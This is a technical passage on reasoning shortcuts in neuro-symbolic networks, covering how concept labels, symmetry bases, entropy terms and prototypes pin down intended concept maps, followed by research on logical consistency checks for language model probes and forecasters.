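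Some relations can fix a concept's meaning as a label would. In MNIST-Half, 0 + 0 = 0 forces the network to read 0 correctly, because 0 is the only digit equal to its own double. But this works only if such a relation exists and someone finds it, whereas a person can label any value they recognise.

### Counting with labels

For an unrestricted network and full support, the product formula needs only a small change. C_y is again the set of combinations with the answer y, and ν_y is the number of them that a person has labelled in full. A labelled combination has one possible reading and each of the others still has |C_y|, so Marconato and colleagues get

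number of surviving maps = ∏ over y of |C_y|^(|C_y| − ν_y).

If maps must be one-to-one, the labelled combinations use up ν_y of the readings. The remaining combinations can share out the remaining readings in (|C_y| − ν_y)! ways, which replaces the factor for y. For the car, which has three scenes that mean "stop", the counts are:

| Labelled "stop" scenes | Maps left | One-to-one maps left |
|---|---|---|
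| 0 | 27 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

A label on the empty road changes nothing, because only that scene means "go" and the network already had to read it correctly.

An unrestricted network needs many labels to pin down what its concepts mean. In digit addition, it needs labels for 98 of the 100 pairs, all except 0 + 0 and 9 + 9. If maps must be one-to-one, one pair for each of the 19 sums can go unlabelled, which leaves 81 to label. In three-bit parity, an unrestricted network needs labels for all eight combinations. With a separate network for each bit, one fully labelled image is enough, because it shows whether each network keeps or flips its bit.

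A person can also label only some of the concepts. If every photograph has a label for "pedestrian" but none for "red light", four of the car's 27 maps remain. Joint training with the ambulance left the same four, so the engineer could use either the pedestrian labels or the ambulance's actions, whichever is cheaper.

### Upper and lower bounds

Each label rules out more maps when a network reads one picture at a time and treats all pictures of the same digit alike. In the example with the digits 0 to 3, labeling a 1 reduced the eight one-to-one maps to two, and also labeling a 0 left one. If different digits may share a reading, the same two labels reduce 16 maps to four and then to one.

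The choice of labels matters as well as the number. Labelling a 3 after labelling a 0 adds no information, because those two readings must add up to 3, so the first label already determines the second.

Takemura and colleagues prove general bounds for a learner who doesn't know which of the surviving maps is the intended one and asks an expert for labels, one at a time. Suppose there are k shortcuts, and so k + 1 surviving maps, and each reading is one of r values. Each answer is then one of r values, and q answers can form at most r^q different lists. If two surviving maps would produce the same list of answers, the learner can't tell them apart. A plan that works whichever map is the intended one therefore needs r^q ≥ k + 1, or

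q ≥ log_r(k + 1).

For the upper bound, the learner asks about every digit on which surviving maps disagree. Any map that matches all the answers is right about those digits, and it is right about the rest because all the surviving maps agree on them. If the learner asks only about digits still in dispute, each answer removes at least one map, so k labels are always enough too.

In MNIST-EvenOdd, 36 maps survive and there are ten possible readings. Since log₁₀ 36 is about 1.6, the learner needs at least two labels. The upper bound is ten, because all ten digits are in dispute. Two labels are enough if one is for an even digit and the other is for an odd digit, because each shift in the earlier table gives every digit a different reading. Marconato and colleagues chose 4 and 9. Of the 45 possible pairs of digits, 25 work, and the other 20 leave six maps.

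The number of labels needed can also equal the upper bound. Suppose the surviving maps are the intended one and ten others, each wrong on a different digit and right on the other nine. The lower bound is again two labels, but each correct label removes only the map that is wrong on that digit, so confirming the intended map takes all ten labels.

An engineer who already knows the intended map can sometimes use fewer labels than the lower bound. If every shortcut misread 0, a single label on a 0 would remove them all, however many there were.

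### Labels and symmetry groups

That kind of luck is impossible if the surviving maps are exactly the symmetries of the relations. Labeling a value then rules out every symmetry that moves it, and the labels identify the intended map when the only symmetry that keeps every labeled value in place is the one that changes nothing. Mathematicians call such a set of values a *base* of the symmetry group, and they have long studied the size of the smallest base.

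del Valle and Roney-Dougal (2025), in *On Cameron's Greedy Conjecture*, give short proofs of two bounds. Two different symmetries can't send every value in a base to the same places, because undoing one after applying the other would keep the whole base in place and still move something. With n values and a base of size b, there are therefore at most n^b symmetries. This is the lower bound of Takemura and colleagues again. In the other direction, every label that isn't wasted at least halves the number of symmetries, so a base without wasted labels has at most log₂ of that number.

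With ten digits, the smallest base can be close to either bound:

| Surviving maps | Number | Lower bound | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap 0 with 5, 1 with 6 and so on, all at once or not at all | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn the wheel | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn the wheel or reverse its direction | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Make any of the same five swaps independently | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Any one-to-one map | 3,628,800 | 7 | 9 |

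The 32 maps in the fourth row need more labels than the 20 in the third, because a label on a 0 does not show whether the network swaps 1 with 6. The number of labels needed depends on how far each label's effect spreads through the relations.

The lower bound is a good guide for a large class of symmetry groups, the *primitive* ones. A group is primitive if it can move any value to any other and no division of the values into blocks survives all its relabellings. (The five independent swaps fail this test because they always keep 0 and 5 together.) Duyan, Halasi and Maróti (2016), in *A proof of Pyber's base size conjecture*, completed the proof that a primitive group never needs more than 45 times the lower bound plus a constant. They also cite a less encouraging result by László Pyber, that for almost all groups of relabellings of n values, the smallest base grows in proportion to n. These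 groups may look nothing like the symmetries of a real task, so the result is more a warning than a prediction about real tasks.

Collapses need separate treatment because no symmetry produces them. If nine digits are labelled, the tenth has one possible reading when the map must be one-to-one, but ten when digits may share a reading. In MNIST-Half, the relations have only the trivial symmetry, so the smallest base is empty. The two collapses remain, however, and removing them requires a label on a 2, a 3 or a 4.

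### Letting a program choose the labels

Takemura and colleagues also tested a program that picks the labels. Their solver finds a shortcut, the program adds the correct label for one output that the shortcut gets wrong, and this repeats until the solver finds no more shortcuts. They call this *greedy repair* and compared it with choosing labels at random on eight benchmark tasks, allowing up to 100 rounds. In these tests, different outputs could share a reading.

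| Task | Outputs | Labels added by greedy repair | Labels added by random repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Kandinsky, reduced version | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | failed | 7.1 on average, in 80% of runs |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 21 | failed |
| SDD-OIA, with synthetic driving scenes | 21 | failed | failed |

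On the digit tasks, one or two labels were enough because exact sums let a label for one digit determine the meaning of others. On BDD-OIA and the Kandinsky task, the program labelled every output, so the relations saved no labels. This may be partly because these tasks had few hand-made examples, and more examples would have supplied more relations.

The failures are harder to explain. A shortcut that satisfies all the labels so far can be wrong only about unlabelled outputs. Greedy repair therefore labels a new output in every round, and should finish in at most 21 rounds on SDD-OIA and eight on CLE4EVR. Takemura and colleagues describe the failure on SDD-OIA as consistent with the difficulty of finding the smallest repair, but labelling every output is always a repair, even if not a small one. The program or its search limits are probably at fault.

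Finding the smallest repair is difficult. Suppose labels come in packages, as when a person labels several concepts in one photograph, and no relations spread their effect. Every output then needs a label from some package, so choosing the fewest packages is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. For example, there might be six outputs, A to F, and three packages that label A, B and C; D, E and F; and A, B, D and E. A program that starts with the largest package needs all three, although the first two would have been enough.

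The problem is still hard with single labels. Every symmetry except the trivial one must move at least one labelled value. *The Parameterized Complexity of some Permutation Group Problems* (2013) points out that if all the symmetries are already listed, finding the smallest base is essentially a *hitting set* problem, which is equivalent to set cover. Kenneth Blaha proved that finding the smallest base is NP-hard for groups described more compactly. He also analysed a simple method that always labels a value the remaining symmetries can move to the most places. In the four-digit example, this method labels a 0 and then a 1 or a 2, but never a 3. For n values, it needs at most about ln ln n times as many labels as the smallest base, which is a factor of 2.6 for a million values. According to *The Parameterized Complexity of Fixing Number and Vertex Individualization in Graphs* (2016), no fast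 method can improve on this factor unless P = NP.

All these methods need the surviving maps or their symmetries, and nobody has a usable list of them for a large task. An alternative is to have people label the concepts for which a trained model's predictions are least certain. In their overview of reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues report that this reduces the number of labels needed if the uncertainty comes from BEARS, the method that trains several networks to follow different maps. The uncertainty of a single ordinary network often doesn't help, because the network may follow one shortcut with complete confidence.

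### Cases that nobody can label

People can label only what they can judge. Suppose the odd digits in the EvenOdd pictures are too smudged to read. Labels on all five even digits would still leave six ways to read the odd ones. More labelled pictures of even digits would not rule out any of them, because no sum in the data combines an even digit with an odd one.

A single sum that joins them is enough. If the engineer knows that a clear 4 and a smudged 5 add up to 9, perhaps because a till printed the total, the label on the 4 fixes the reading of the 5. The sums among the odd digits then fix the rest, with 5 fixing 1, 1 fixing 9, 9 fixing 3 and 3 fixing 7. A weaker link may rule out only some of the six maps. Knowing that the smudged 7 is larger than the 4 would leave three.

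Labels on easy cases settle a hard case exactly when all the surviving maps that match the labels agree on it. Whether they agree can depend on what the labels turn out to be. If the ferry always runs when the bridge is closed, learning that the bridge is closed settles whether the ferry is running, but learning that it is open doesn't. The relation also has to hold for the hard cases, and we need a reason to believe it does other than having checked it on the easy ones.

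A label on a neat 7 settles how the network reads a scrawled 7 only if the network treats the two alike. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, build a network that compares each picture with the average of a few labelled pictures of each digit. Their count of the remaining shortcuts assumes that all pictures of a digit lie closest to the same average, so the network treats them alike. Without this assumption, the engineer would need separate information about the scrawled 7, such as its sum with a neat 3.

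An engineer can sometimes link easy cases to hard ones by making the hard cases from the easy ones. If someone labels a pedestrian in a daylight photograph and then darkens the picture, the label still applies because the pedestrian is still there. The label carries over to real night scenes only if the network processes them in the same way as darkened photographs.

Links spread mistakes as well as correct labels. If a person labels a 4 as a 5, the EvenOdd sums force the network to read 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7, so it misreads all five digits while still getting every sum right. A correct label on any other even digit would expose the mistake, because no map could then satisfy both labels and the sums. It can therefore be worth collecting more labels than the minimum.

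Real labels contain such mistakes. In BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues found many scenes where turning left was correct but the labels marked the concepts that permit it as absent. The networks they trained on these labels learned to report the concepts as absent too. The engineer could have caught this before training by applying the driving rule to the labels, because the rule would have given "don't turn left" for scenes where the recorded answer was to turn left.

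## Whether training finds the intended concepts

In MNIST-EvenOdd, correct labels for a 4 and a 9 leave only the intended map. But when Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog with labels for those two digits in 2023, its concept score stayed at 0.1 out of 100. Counting can identify which maps the checks permit and which of those a network can express, but not which map training will select or whether it will reach a permitted map at all.

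### How often networks take a shortcut

To rule out gaps in the data as the cause, Marconato and colleagues used two tasks, three-bit parity and the addition of two digits, with training data that contained every combination of concept values. They kept training new models until they had 30 of each type with a likelihood of at least 0.95, which means nearly perfect answers. Then they checked how many had learned the wrong concepts.

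| Task | How the network reads the input | Maps left | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | All bits together | 65,536 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition | Both digits together | 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Parity | One bit at a time | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition | One digit at a time | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(No number of models out of 30 gives 82.9%, but 29 out of 35 would.)

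The zeros agree with the count. If only the intended map survives, a network with nearly perfect answers has no other map to use.

When the network processed both digits together, training with the Semantic Loss still produced the right concepts in about one run in six, far more often than choosing a map at random would. Training seems to favour the intended map, probably because reading a 7 the same way in every pair is simpler than giving each of the 100 pairs its own reading. But this bias was too weak to prevent a shortcut in most runs.

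### When two labels should be enough

On EvenOdd, every network read one digit at a time, and 36 maps survive. Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1 for their answers and 0.3 for their concepts, averaged over ten runs. In the run with the best answers, the network used only three different readings for all ten digits. Just two of the 36 maps do this. One of them reads the digits 0 to 9 as

3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7,

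and the other reads them as 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6. Both get all eight sums right and all ten digits wrong.

A random choice among the 36 maps would have done better. Eleven of them read all the even digits or all the odd digits correctly, and an average score of 0.3 means that none of the ten runs found one of these. Ten random choices would miss all eleven only about 3% of the time. Training seems biased toward maps that merge many digits. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues likewise report that neuro-symbolic models often collapse their concepts into a few combinations.

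Besides labels, Marconato and colleagues tried a reconstruction penalty and an *entropy term* in 2023, which rewards the network for using all ten readings about equally often across the whole dataset. The table gives the average concept scores.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
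| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels and entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Labels, entropy term and reconstruction | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The labels failed for a different reason in each model. In the run where DeepProbLog's answers were best, it misread even the 4s and 9s, so it hadn't fitted the labels it was given. Its answers were also often wrong, with a score of 84.9. It therefore hadn't reached any surviving map, and we can't predict what such a network will do by counting surviving maps.

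The model trained with the Semantic Loss read the 4s and 9s correctly, and two correct digits out of ten would give a score of about 20. It still misread the other eight because its second network can turn wrong readings into right sums, so the labels for 4 and 9 no longer determine the rest.

For Logic Tensor Networks, Marconato and colleagues gave the concept labels a weight of only 0.01, because they interfered with learning the sums. The team chose such settings mainly by how good the answers were on validation data. An engineer with few concept labels would probably do the same, and could end up with settings that give the labels almost no influence.

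The entropy term helps because it penalises collapses. On a scale where 1 means the network uses all ten readings equally often, the intended map scores 0.98 and the first three-reading map scores 0.47. The shift by five also scores 0.98, because it too uses all ten readings, but the labels rule it out. Each remedy deals with a shortcut that the other handles badly, which may be why combining them worked much better than using either alone.

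On the BDD-OIA driving scenes, the entropy term raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 48.1 without worsening its choice of actions. That is still well below the 60.5 it reached with concept labels.

### Errors around zero

Xu studied the mistakes that remain when only the intended map passes the checks. Ten networks learned to add two handwritten digits and ten learned to multiply them, each from 6,000 random pairs. Each network read the digits one at a time. All pairs of digits could occur, and for networks of this kind, the sums or products of equal digits (c + c = 2c or c × c = c²) are enough to determine every reading.

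The networks learned the intended concepts. They read both digits correctly in about 97% of 20,000 tests per task. In some of the remaining tests, they misread one or both digits but still gave the right answer. These are occasional misreadings rather than the result of a wrong concept map, though Xu calls each one a shortcut.

On the addition task, all 647 errors changed the answer. On the multiplication task, 94 of 602 errors left the answer unchanged, and in all 94 the correct product was 0. In 92 of these, the network recognised a zero and misread the other digit. In the other two, both digits were zeros and it misread one.

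Twelve other answers also looked risky. For example, a sum of 2 can come from 1 + 1 or 0 + 2, and no relabelling shared by both digits turns 1 + 1 into 0 + 2. The same problem affects the even sums from 4 to 16 and the products 4, 9, 16 and 36. In 12,000 tests with these answers, no network gave the right answer with the wrong digits.

Arithmetic explains most of this. If one digit is 0, the network can misread the other and still get the product right. For any other product, and for every sum, it would have to misread both digits in a way that leaves the answer unchanged, such as reading 3 × 4 as 2 × 6. Xu simulated networks that misread each digit independently, at the rates seen in the trained ones. In the simulation, 99.9% of the errors that left the answer unchanged also occurred where the product was 0. We can therefore learn little about training from where the 94 errors occurred.

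Their number says more. The trained networks made 9.4 such errors each, compared with 6.2 in the simulation, and all ten networks exceeded their simulated rate. The loss function suggests a reason. If the network gives the left picture a probability p of being a zero and the right picture a probability q, the probability of the answer 0 is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

If p is 0.99, raising q from 0.01 to 0.9 increases the probability of the answer only from 0.9901 to 0.999. Training therefore hardly corrects how the networks read the right-hand picture, whatever it shows. But when Xu supplied the correct digits for a quarter of the pairs with a product of 0, the networks made 101 such errors instead of 94, so this lack of correction may not fully explain the errors.

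The errors followed the rule rather than the shape of the digit. Xu renamed the values in the multiplication table so that 7 took the role of 0, and 7 times anything was 7. All 33 errors that left the answer unchanged then occurred where the correct answer was 7. Using a separate network for each position made little difference. Multiplication had 101 such errors, all where the correct answer was 0, and addition had one, where the network read 2 + 7 as 7 + 2.

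Errors that leave the answer unchanged were far more common in a task with weaker checks. Twenty networks were trained only to tell whether two artificial objects matched in colour, shape and material. In 20,223 of 30,000 tests with matching objects, they gave the right answer with wrong concepts. Xu made the inputs noisy to produce many errors, so the rule's ambiguity explains only part of that number.

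### What a finite training set guarantees

The counts assume unlimited data, but real networks learn from a sample. Suppose the intended map fits every sum in the data, a single shortcut fits all but one, and that one sum makes up 1% of the data. A sample of 300 examples misses it about 5% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 only about 0.004% of the time. If it makes up 0.01% of the data, 1,000 examples miss it about 90% of the time. So if the intended map is the only one that fits unlimited data, it is likely to be the only one that fits a modest sample only if the cases that rule out shortcuts aren't too rare.

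This calculation treats all pictures of a digit alike, as He and Li do. The chance of missing the decisive case shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, which fits their finding that the number of examples needed grows logarithmically.

A real network may read most 8s correctly and some of them as 3s. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved a guarantee for this case in 2023, which Marconato and colleagues explain in their overview. The guarantee requires that one network reads each of k inputs separately, and that the rule gives different answers when all the inputs have one value and when they all have another. Adding two digits meets the second condition because 8 + 8 and 3 + 3 have different sums. Two-bit parity doesn't, because 0 and 0 have the same parity as 1 and 1.

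To see how the condition helps, suppose that all ten digits are equally common, that the pictures in a pair are independent, and that the network classifies a share e of the 8s as 3s. One pair in 100 consists of two 8s. In a share e² of those pairs, the network classifies both as 3s and outputs 6 instead of 16. The share of wrong answers is therefore at least e²/100. If only one answer in 10,000 is wrong, e can be at most 10%.

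That bound is pessimistic for addition, where misreading a single digit changes the sum, but the argument also works for rules where the answer changes only when two inputs are misread. With k inputs, the concept error is at most proportional to the kth root of the answer error, and the number of examples needed for a concept error of ε grows slightly faster than 1/εᵏ. Halving the acceptable concept error takes a little over four times as many examples with two inputs, and a little over eight times as many with three.

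EvenOdd satisfies the condition on the rule, but its data contain no pair of equal digits, so the argument doesn't apply and shortcuts survive.

For unrestricted networks, Yang and colleagues proved a negative result in 2024. They measure a rule by the average number of concept combinations that an answer rules out. In the driving example, "go" rules out three of the four combinations and "stop" rules out one. If the four scenes are equally common, the average is

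¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1 = 1.5,

while the highest possible value is 3. Whenever the average is below the highest value, some network has perfect answers and an infinite concept loss.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true concepts, so it becomes infinite if that probability is zero in even a small share of the scenes. A car that misreports the traffic light only when somebody is on the road has the same infinite loss as a car that confuses every pedestrian with a red light. The theorem shows that perfect answers don't guarantee good concepts, but it doesn't distinguish harmless shortcuts from dangerous ones.

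The positive guarantee also covers only networks that fit all the training answers, and training sometimes doesn't produce one. DeepProbLog, for example, failed to fit two digit labels on EvenOdd.

### Comparing pictures with labelled examples

A few labels may do more if they affect how the network reads every picture. The network of Andolfi and Giunchiglia does this by comparing each picture with a *prototype* of each concept, the average of its labelled examples. It turns the pictures into lists of numbers and gives a picture a higher probability of showing a concept the closer it is to that concept's prototype:

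probability of c = exp(−d_c²) / (sum of exp(−d²) over all concepts),

where d_c is the distance to the prototype of c. If a picture has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for 4, a squared distance of 3 from the one for 9, and is far from all the others, the network gives 4 a probability of about 88% and 9 about 12%.

This changes what the network learns from pictures without labels. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's example, a dog picture lies closest to the prototype for "dog". When the network adjusts its concepts to fit the rules, the size of the correction is about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat", 0.25 for "duck" and 0.0005 for "shark". In an ordinary network, all four corrections would be about 1.0. The rules still determine which readings are acceptable, but similarity now influences which of those readings training moves towards.

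With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4 to 96 on EvenOdd and from 25 to 94 on Kand-Logic, the task about coloured shapes. On EvenOdd this takes ten labels, though two are enough in principle. Two labels had not helped ordinary DeepProbLog, so the extra eight are worth adding if they make training reliable.

The assumption that pictures of the same concept end up close together is plausible for handwritten digits and simple shapes, but less so for a concept such as "the road is clear", which can look very different from one street to the next. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, prototypes don't prevent all shortcuts on BDD-OIA.

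In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) use prototypes to choose between whole combinations of concepts. If two pictured digits add up to 10, the possible pairs include 1 and 9, 2 and 8, and 3 and 7. The method ranks the pairs by how well the pictures match the prototypes and trains the network towards the best ones. An earlier method ranked them only by the network's own predictions, which are uninformative at the start of training. With one labelled example per digit, digit accuracy on EvenOdd rose from 27% to 96%.

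They also trained a network to decide whether a 4 × 4 Sudoku board of handwritten digits is valid. Accuracy on the digits rose from 32% with the earlier method to 99%. The earlier figure was low because the rules of Sudoku treat all four digits alike, so any of the 4! = 24 one-to-one relabellings keeps valid boards valid and invalid boards invalid. A relabelling picked at random gets 25% of the digits right on average. More boards wouldn't have helped, but labels for three of the digits rule out every one-to-one relabelling except the correct one.

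These comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from the prototypes and how much from having labels, because the earlier method used no prototypes. Galván-López and colleagues also compared their program with the prototype method of Andolfi and Giunchiglia. The two methods recovered concepts about equally well, but the newer one took up to 50% less time per pass through the data and didn't need a new loss function for each task.

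### Spreading belief over the surviving maps

When no more labels are available, a network can still show which concepts it can't determine. Suppose an engineer trains six networks on EvenOdd, and each learns a different one of the six shifts for the even digits, and likewise for the odd digits. All six networks get every sum right, but they classify a 4 as 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 respectively, so the average of their predictions gives each of these digits a probability of one in six.

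BEARS, which Marconato, van Krieken and others introduced in 2024, works this way. Networks trained separately may all learn the same shortcut, as the collapses on EvenOdd suggest, so BEARS adds a loss term that pushes them towards different concepts. The overview by Marconato and colleagues reports that five to ten networks were enough in experiments, and that BEARS exposed shortcuts better than other common ways of estimating a network's uncertainty.

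If networks all give the right answers but disagree about the concepts, the checks allow more than one map. Agreement is much weaker evidence that there is only one, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

A single network could in principle spread probability over several maps in the same way, but most neuro-symbolic models treat the concepts as independent. An even mixture of two maps can then give some probability to a wrong answer, as with the car that stopped with a probability of only 0.75. Training penalises this and so pushes the network towards certainty about one of the two maps, even if it is the wrong one. Van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for most rules, the independence assumption prevents a network from spreading probability in this way.

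Their later model, NeSyDM, avoids the problem by filling in the concepts step by step. In two-bit parity, for example, it can read a picture of the bits 1 and 0 by choosing the first bit at random and then giving the second the opposite value. It then produces (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half, and both give the right answer. NeSyDM needs only one network. According to Marconato and colleagues, it matched or beat BEARS in how well its confidence reflected its accuracy and how well it recognised concepts in unfamiliar data.

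None of this by itself makes the concepts more accurate. The six EvenOdd networks would still assign a probability of only one in six to the correct reading of a 4. But the engineer can see from the spread where a label would help. Once the networks fit both the sums and a label for a 4, they will disagree only about the odd digits.

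## What consistency checks have shown about language models

A digit network has a separate output for each digit, so an engineer knows what each output is supposed to mean, but a language model has no output marked "true". Researchers have used logic to look for a representation of truth inside the model, since such a representation should follow the same rules as truth. They have also used logical rules to test and train models' answers. In each case, the rules may make the answers more accurate, or only more consistent with each other.

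### Looking for truth with negation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method called *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A language model reads both, and the researchers record its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No", because otherwise the last word would be the most obvious difference. Then they train a *probe*, a small formula that turns activations into a probability of being true. If the probe gives the "Yes" statement a probability p and the "No" statement a probability q, the loss is

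(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. Giving both statements 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term penalises that. The loss is zero only if one statement gets 1 and the other gets 0.

CCS trains its probe without correct answers. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. The loss is the same if the probe swaps true and false, so Burns and colleagues used the answer key to choose whichever direction was more accurate. They pointed out that checking conjunctions could identify the right direction without an answer key, because swapping true and false can make the probe's answers about conjunctions inconsistent.

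In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions passes the negation test, which earlier researchers had expected few features besides truth to pass. For example, a probe has zero loss if it gives "Yes" a 1 and "No" a 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and does the reverse for all other questions. With n questions there are 2ⁿ such solutions, as many as there are ways to assign true or false to n logically independent statements. A simple probe can't express them all, so the proof doesn't determine which one training will find.

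Farquhar and colleagues therefore changed the text and kept the loss the same. They took prompts about whether a film review was positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each one. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of them identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead mentioned whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive, the probes predicted Alice's opinion, though Farquhar and colleagues note that they may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer's word. Since the loss was the same throughout, it can't have been what made the original probes pick out the right answers.

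A comparison by Burns and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They took the difference between the activations of the two statements in each pair and used a form of *principal component analysis* to find the direction in which these differences varied most. This method has no term for consistency, yet it scored 70.1%, so the negation loss added only about one percentage point. Pairing each statement with its opposite probably helped more, as did truth happening to be prominent in the activations.

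Additional logical rules would probably exclude a feature like "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that they would exclude features that represent other people's beliefs. A language model can predict internet text better if it represents what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe. If those beliefs are coherent, they satisfy every logical rule that the truth satisfies.

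### Chess, bail and forecasts

Testing whether a model's answers are consistent doesn't require access to its activations. Fluri and colleagues tested the chess engine Leela Chess Zero by rotating the board, and found that large errors were rare. Rotation changed the engine's evaluation by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, in 0.09% of 200,000 positions. An evolutionary search for positions that caused errors found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it denied bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

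They then tried to make GPT-4's forecasts more consistent by telling it to work out the opposite question first and answer both together. The share of serious violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But the share rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for reworded questions, and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. The increase for Bayes' rule is only five more failures among 51 sets of questions, so it may be due to chance. There was no sign that consistency on one rule spread to the others.

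Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten checks to questions whose outcomes they knew, which let them compare consistency with accuracy. They scored violations by how much a bettor could be sure of winning. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. Someone who sells a one-dollar ticket on each at those prices collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens. The actual score assumes a market where prices move as the bettor trades. For probabilities p and q, it is

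−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)),

or about 0.01 in this example, which they used as the threshold for failing a check. If the forecaster says 89% and 1%, the total is also off by ten percentage points, but the score is 0.057, because the formula penalises errors near certainty more heavily.

The measure of accuracy was the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The table shows the correlation between violations and inaccuracy across the models. A correlation of 1 would mean that violations tracked inaccuracy perfectly, and a negative one means that the more consistent models tended to forecast worse.

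| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" stays within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| A and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A or B" stays within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

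The conditional check in the first row tracked accuracy better alone than all ten checks did combined, so the kind of check mattered more than the number. One reason may be that some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that always gives 50% passes the negation and rewording checks, but fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. A forecaster that always gives the same probability c passes the conditional check only if c × c = c, so c must be 0 or 1, and both of those fail the negation check. Together, the two checks rule out every constant forecaster, though they still allow any coherent set of probabilities.

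These are correlations between models, and a better model may be better at both consistency and forecasting. For instance, rewording checks can't rule out any relabelling of the answers, so where their results correlated with accuracy, they were probably detecting noise or general weakness in the models.

Paleka and colleagues also tested whether making a model consistent makes it more accurate. They used a program to put several related questions to GPT-4o-mini and adjust its forecasts until nobody could profit from the contradictions. This improved consistency on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve consistency on other checks or accuracy.

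The betting formula helps explain why. It changes 50% and 60% to about 45% and 55%. Suppose we score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the event happens, the first forecast loses about 0.11 and the second gains about 0.12. The pair gains about 0.01 in total whether or not the event happens, and this gain exactly equals the size of the violation. But the forecast for the event itself, the only one the program reports, may not improve. A forecaster can also be badly wrong and have almost no contradictions to remove.

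Newer models still contradict themselves, but often only slightly. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), researchers asked the open model GPT-OSS-120B 14 related questions about a stock's price, for each of 100 combinations of stock and day. A bettor could lock in a profit of at least 0.1% of the stake in 48 cases, but the profit reached 1% in only six.

There is clearer evidence that training for accuracy improves consistency than that training for consistency improves accuracy. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model trained on how real events turned out. Although the training didn't target consistency, the model's betting violations on the checks from Paleka and colleagues fell by 15% overall and by 75% for the "and" rule. Its violations of the negation rule got worse.

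### Training models to agree with themselves

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models for consistency in general, because many failures show up only when someone compares several answers. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) provides good evidence for the claim about failures. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right, but its answers were consistent across logical rewrites only 60.3% of the time. The correct answers to the rewrites follow from the correct answers to the originals, so most of these contradictions must come from errors on the rewrites, which the first score doesn't count.

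It is less clear that training away the contradictions makes the answers more accurate. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) trained the small open model Llama 3.1 8B only on if-then problems and tested it on four kinds of rewrite, including double negation. Adding the paper's method to one common training algorithm reduced contradictions from about 31% to 15%. So consistency can spread from one logical form to others, which it did not do in the forecasting experiments. But the measure compares the model's answers only with each other, so a model that gave the same wrong answer to every version would get a perfect score.

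*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) reports both agreement and accuracy. The researchers trained two models on medical calculations and gave their written reasoning to five other models. The five agreed with each other more often after the two were trained. They also became more accurate with one trained model's reasoning, but their average accuracy stayed flat with the other's.

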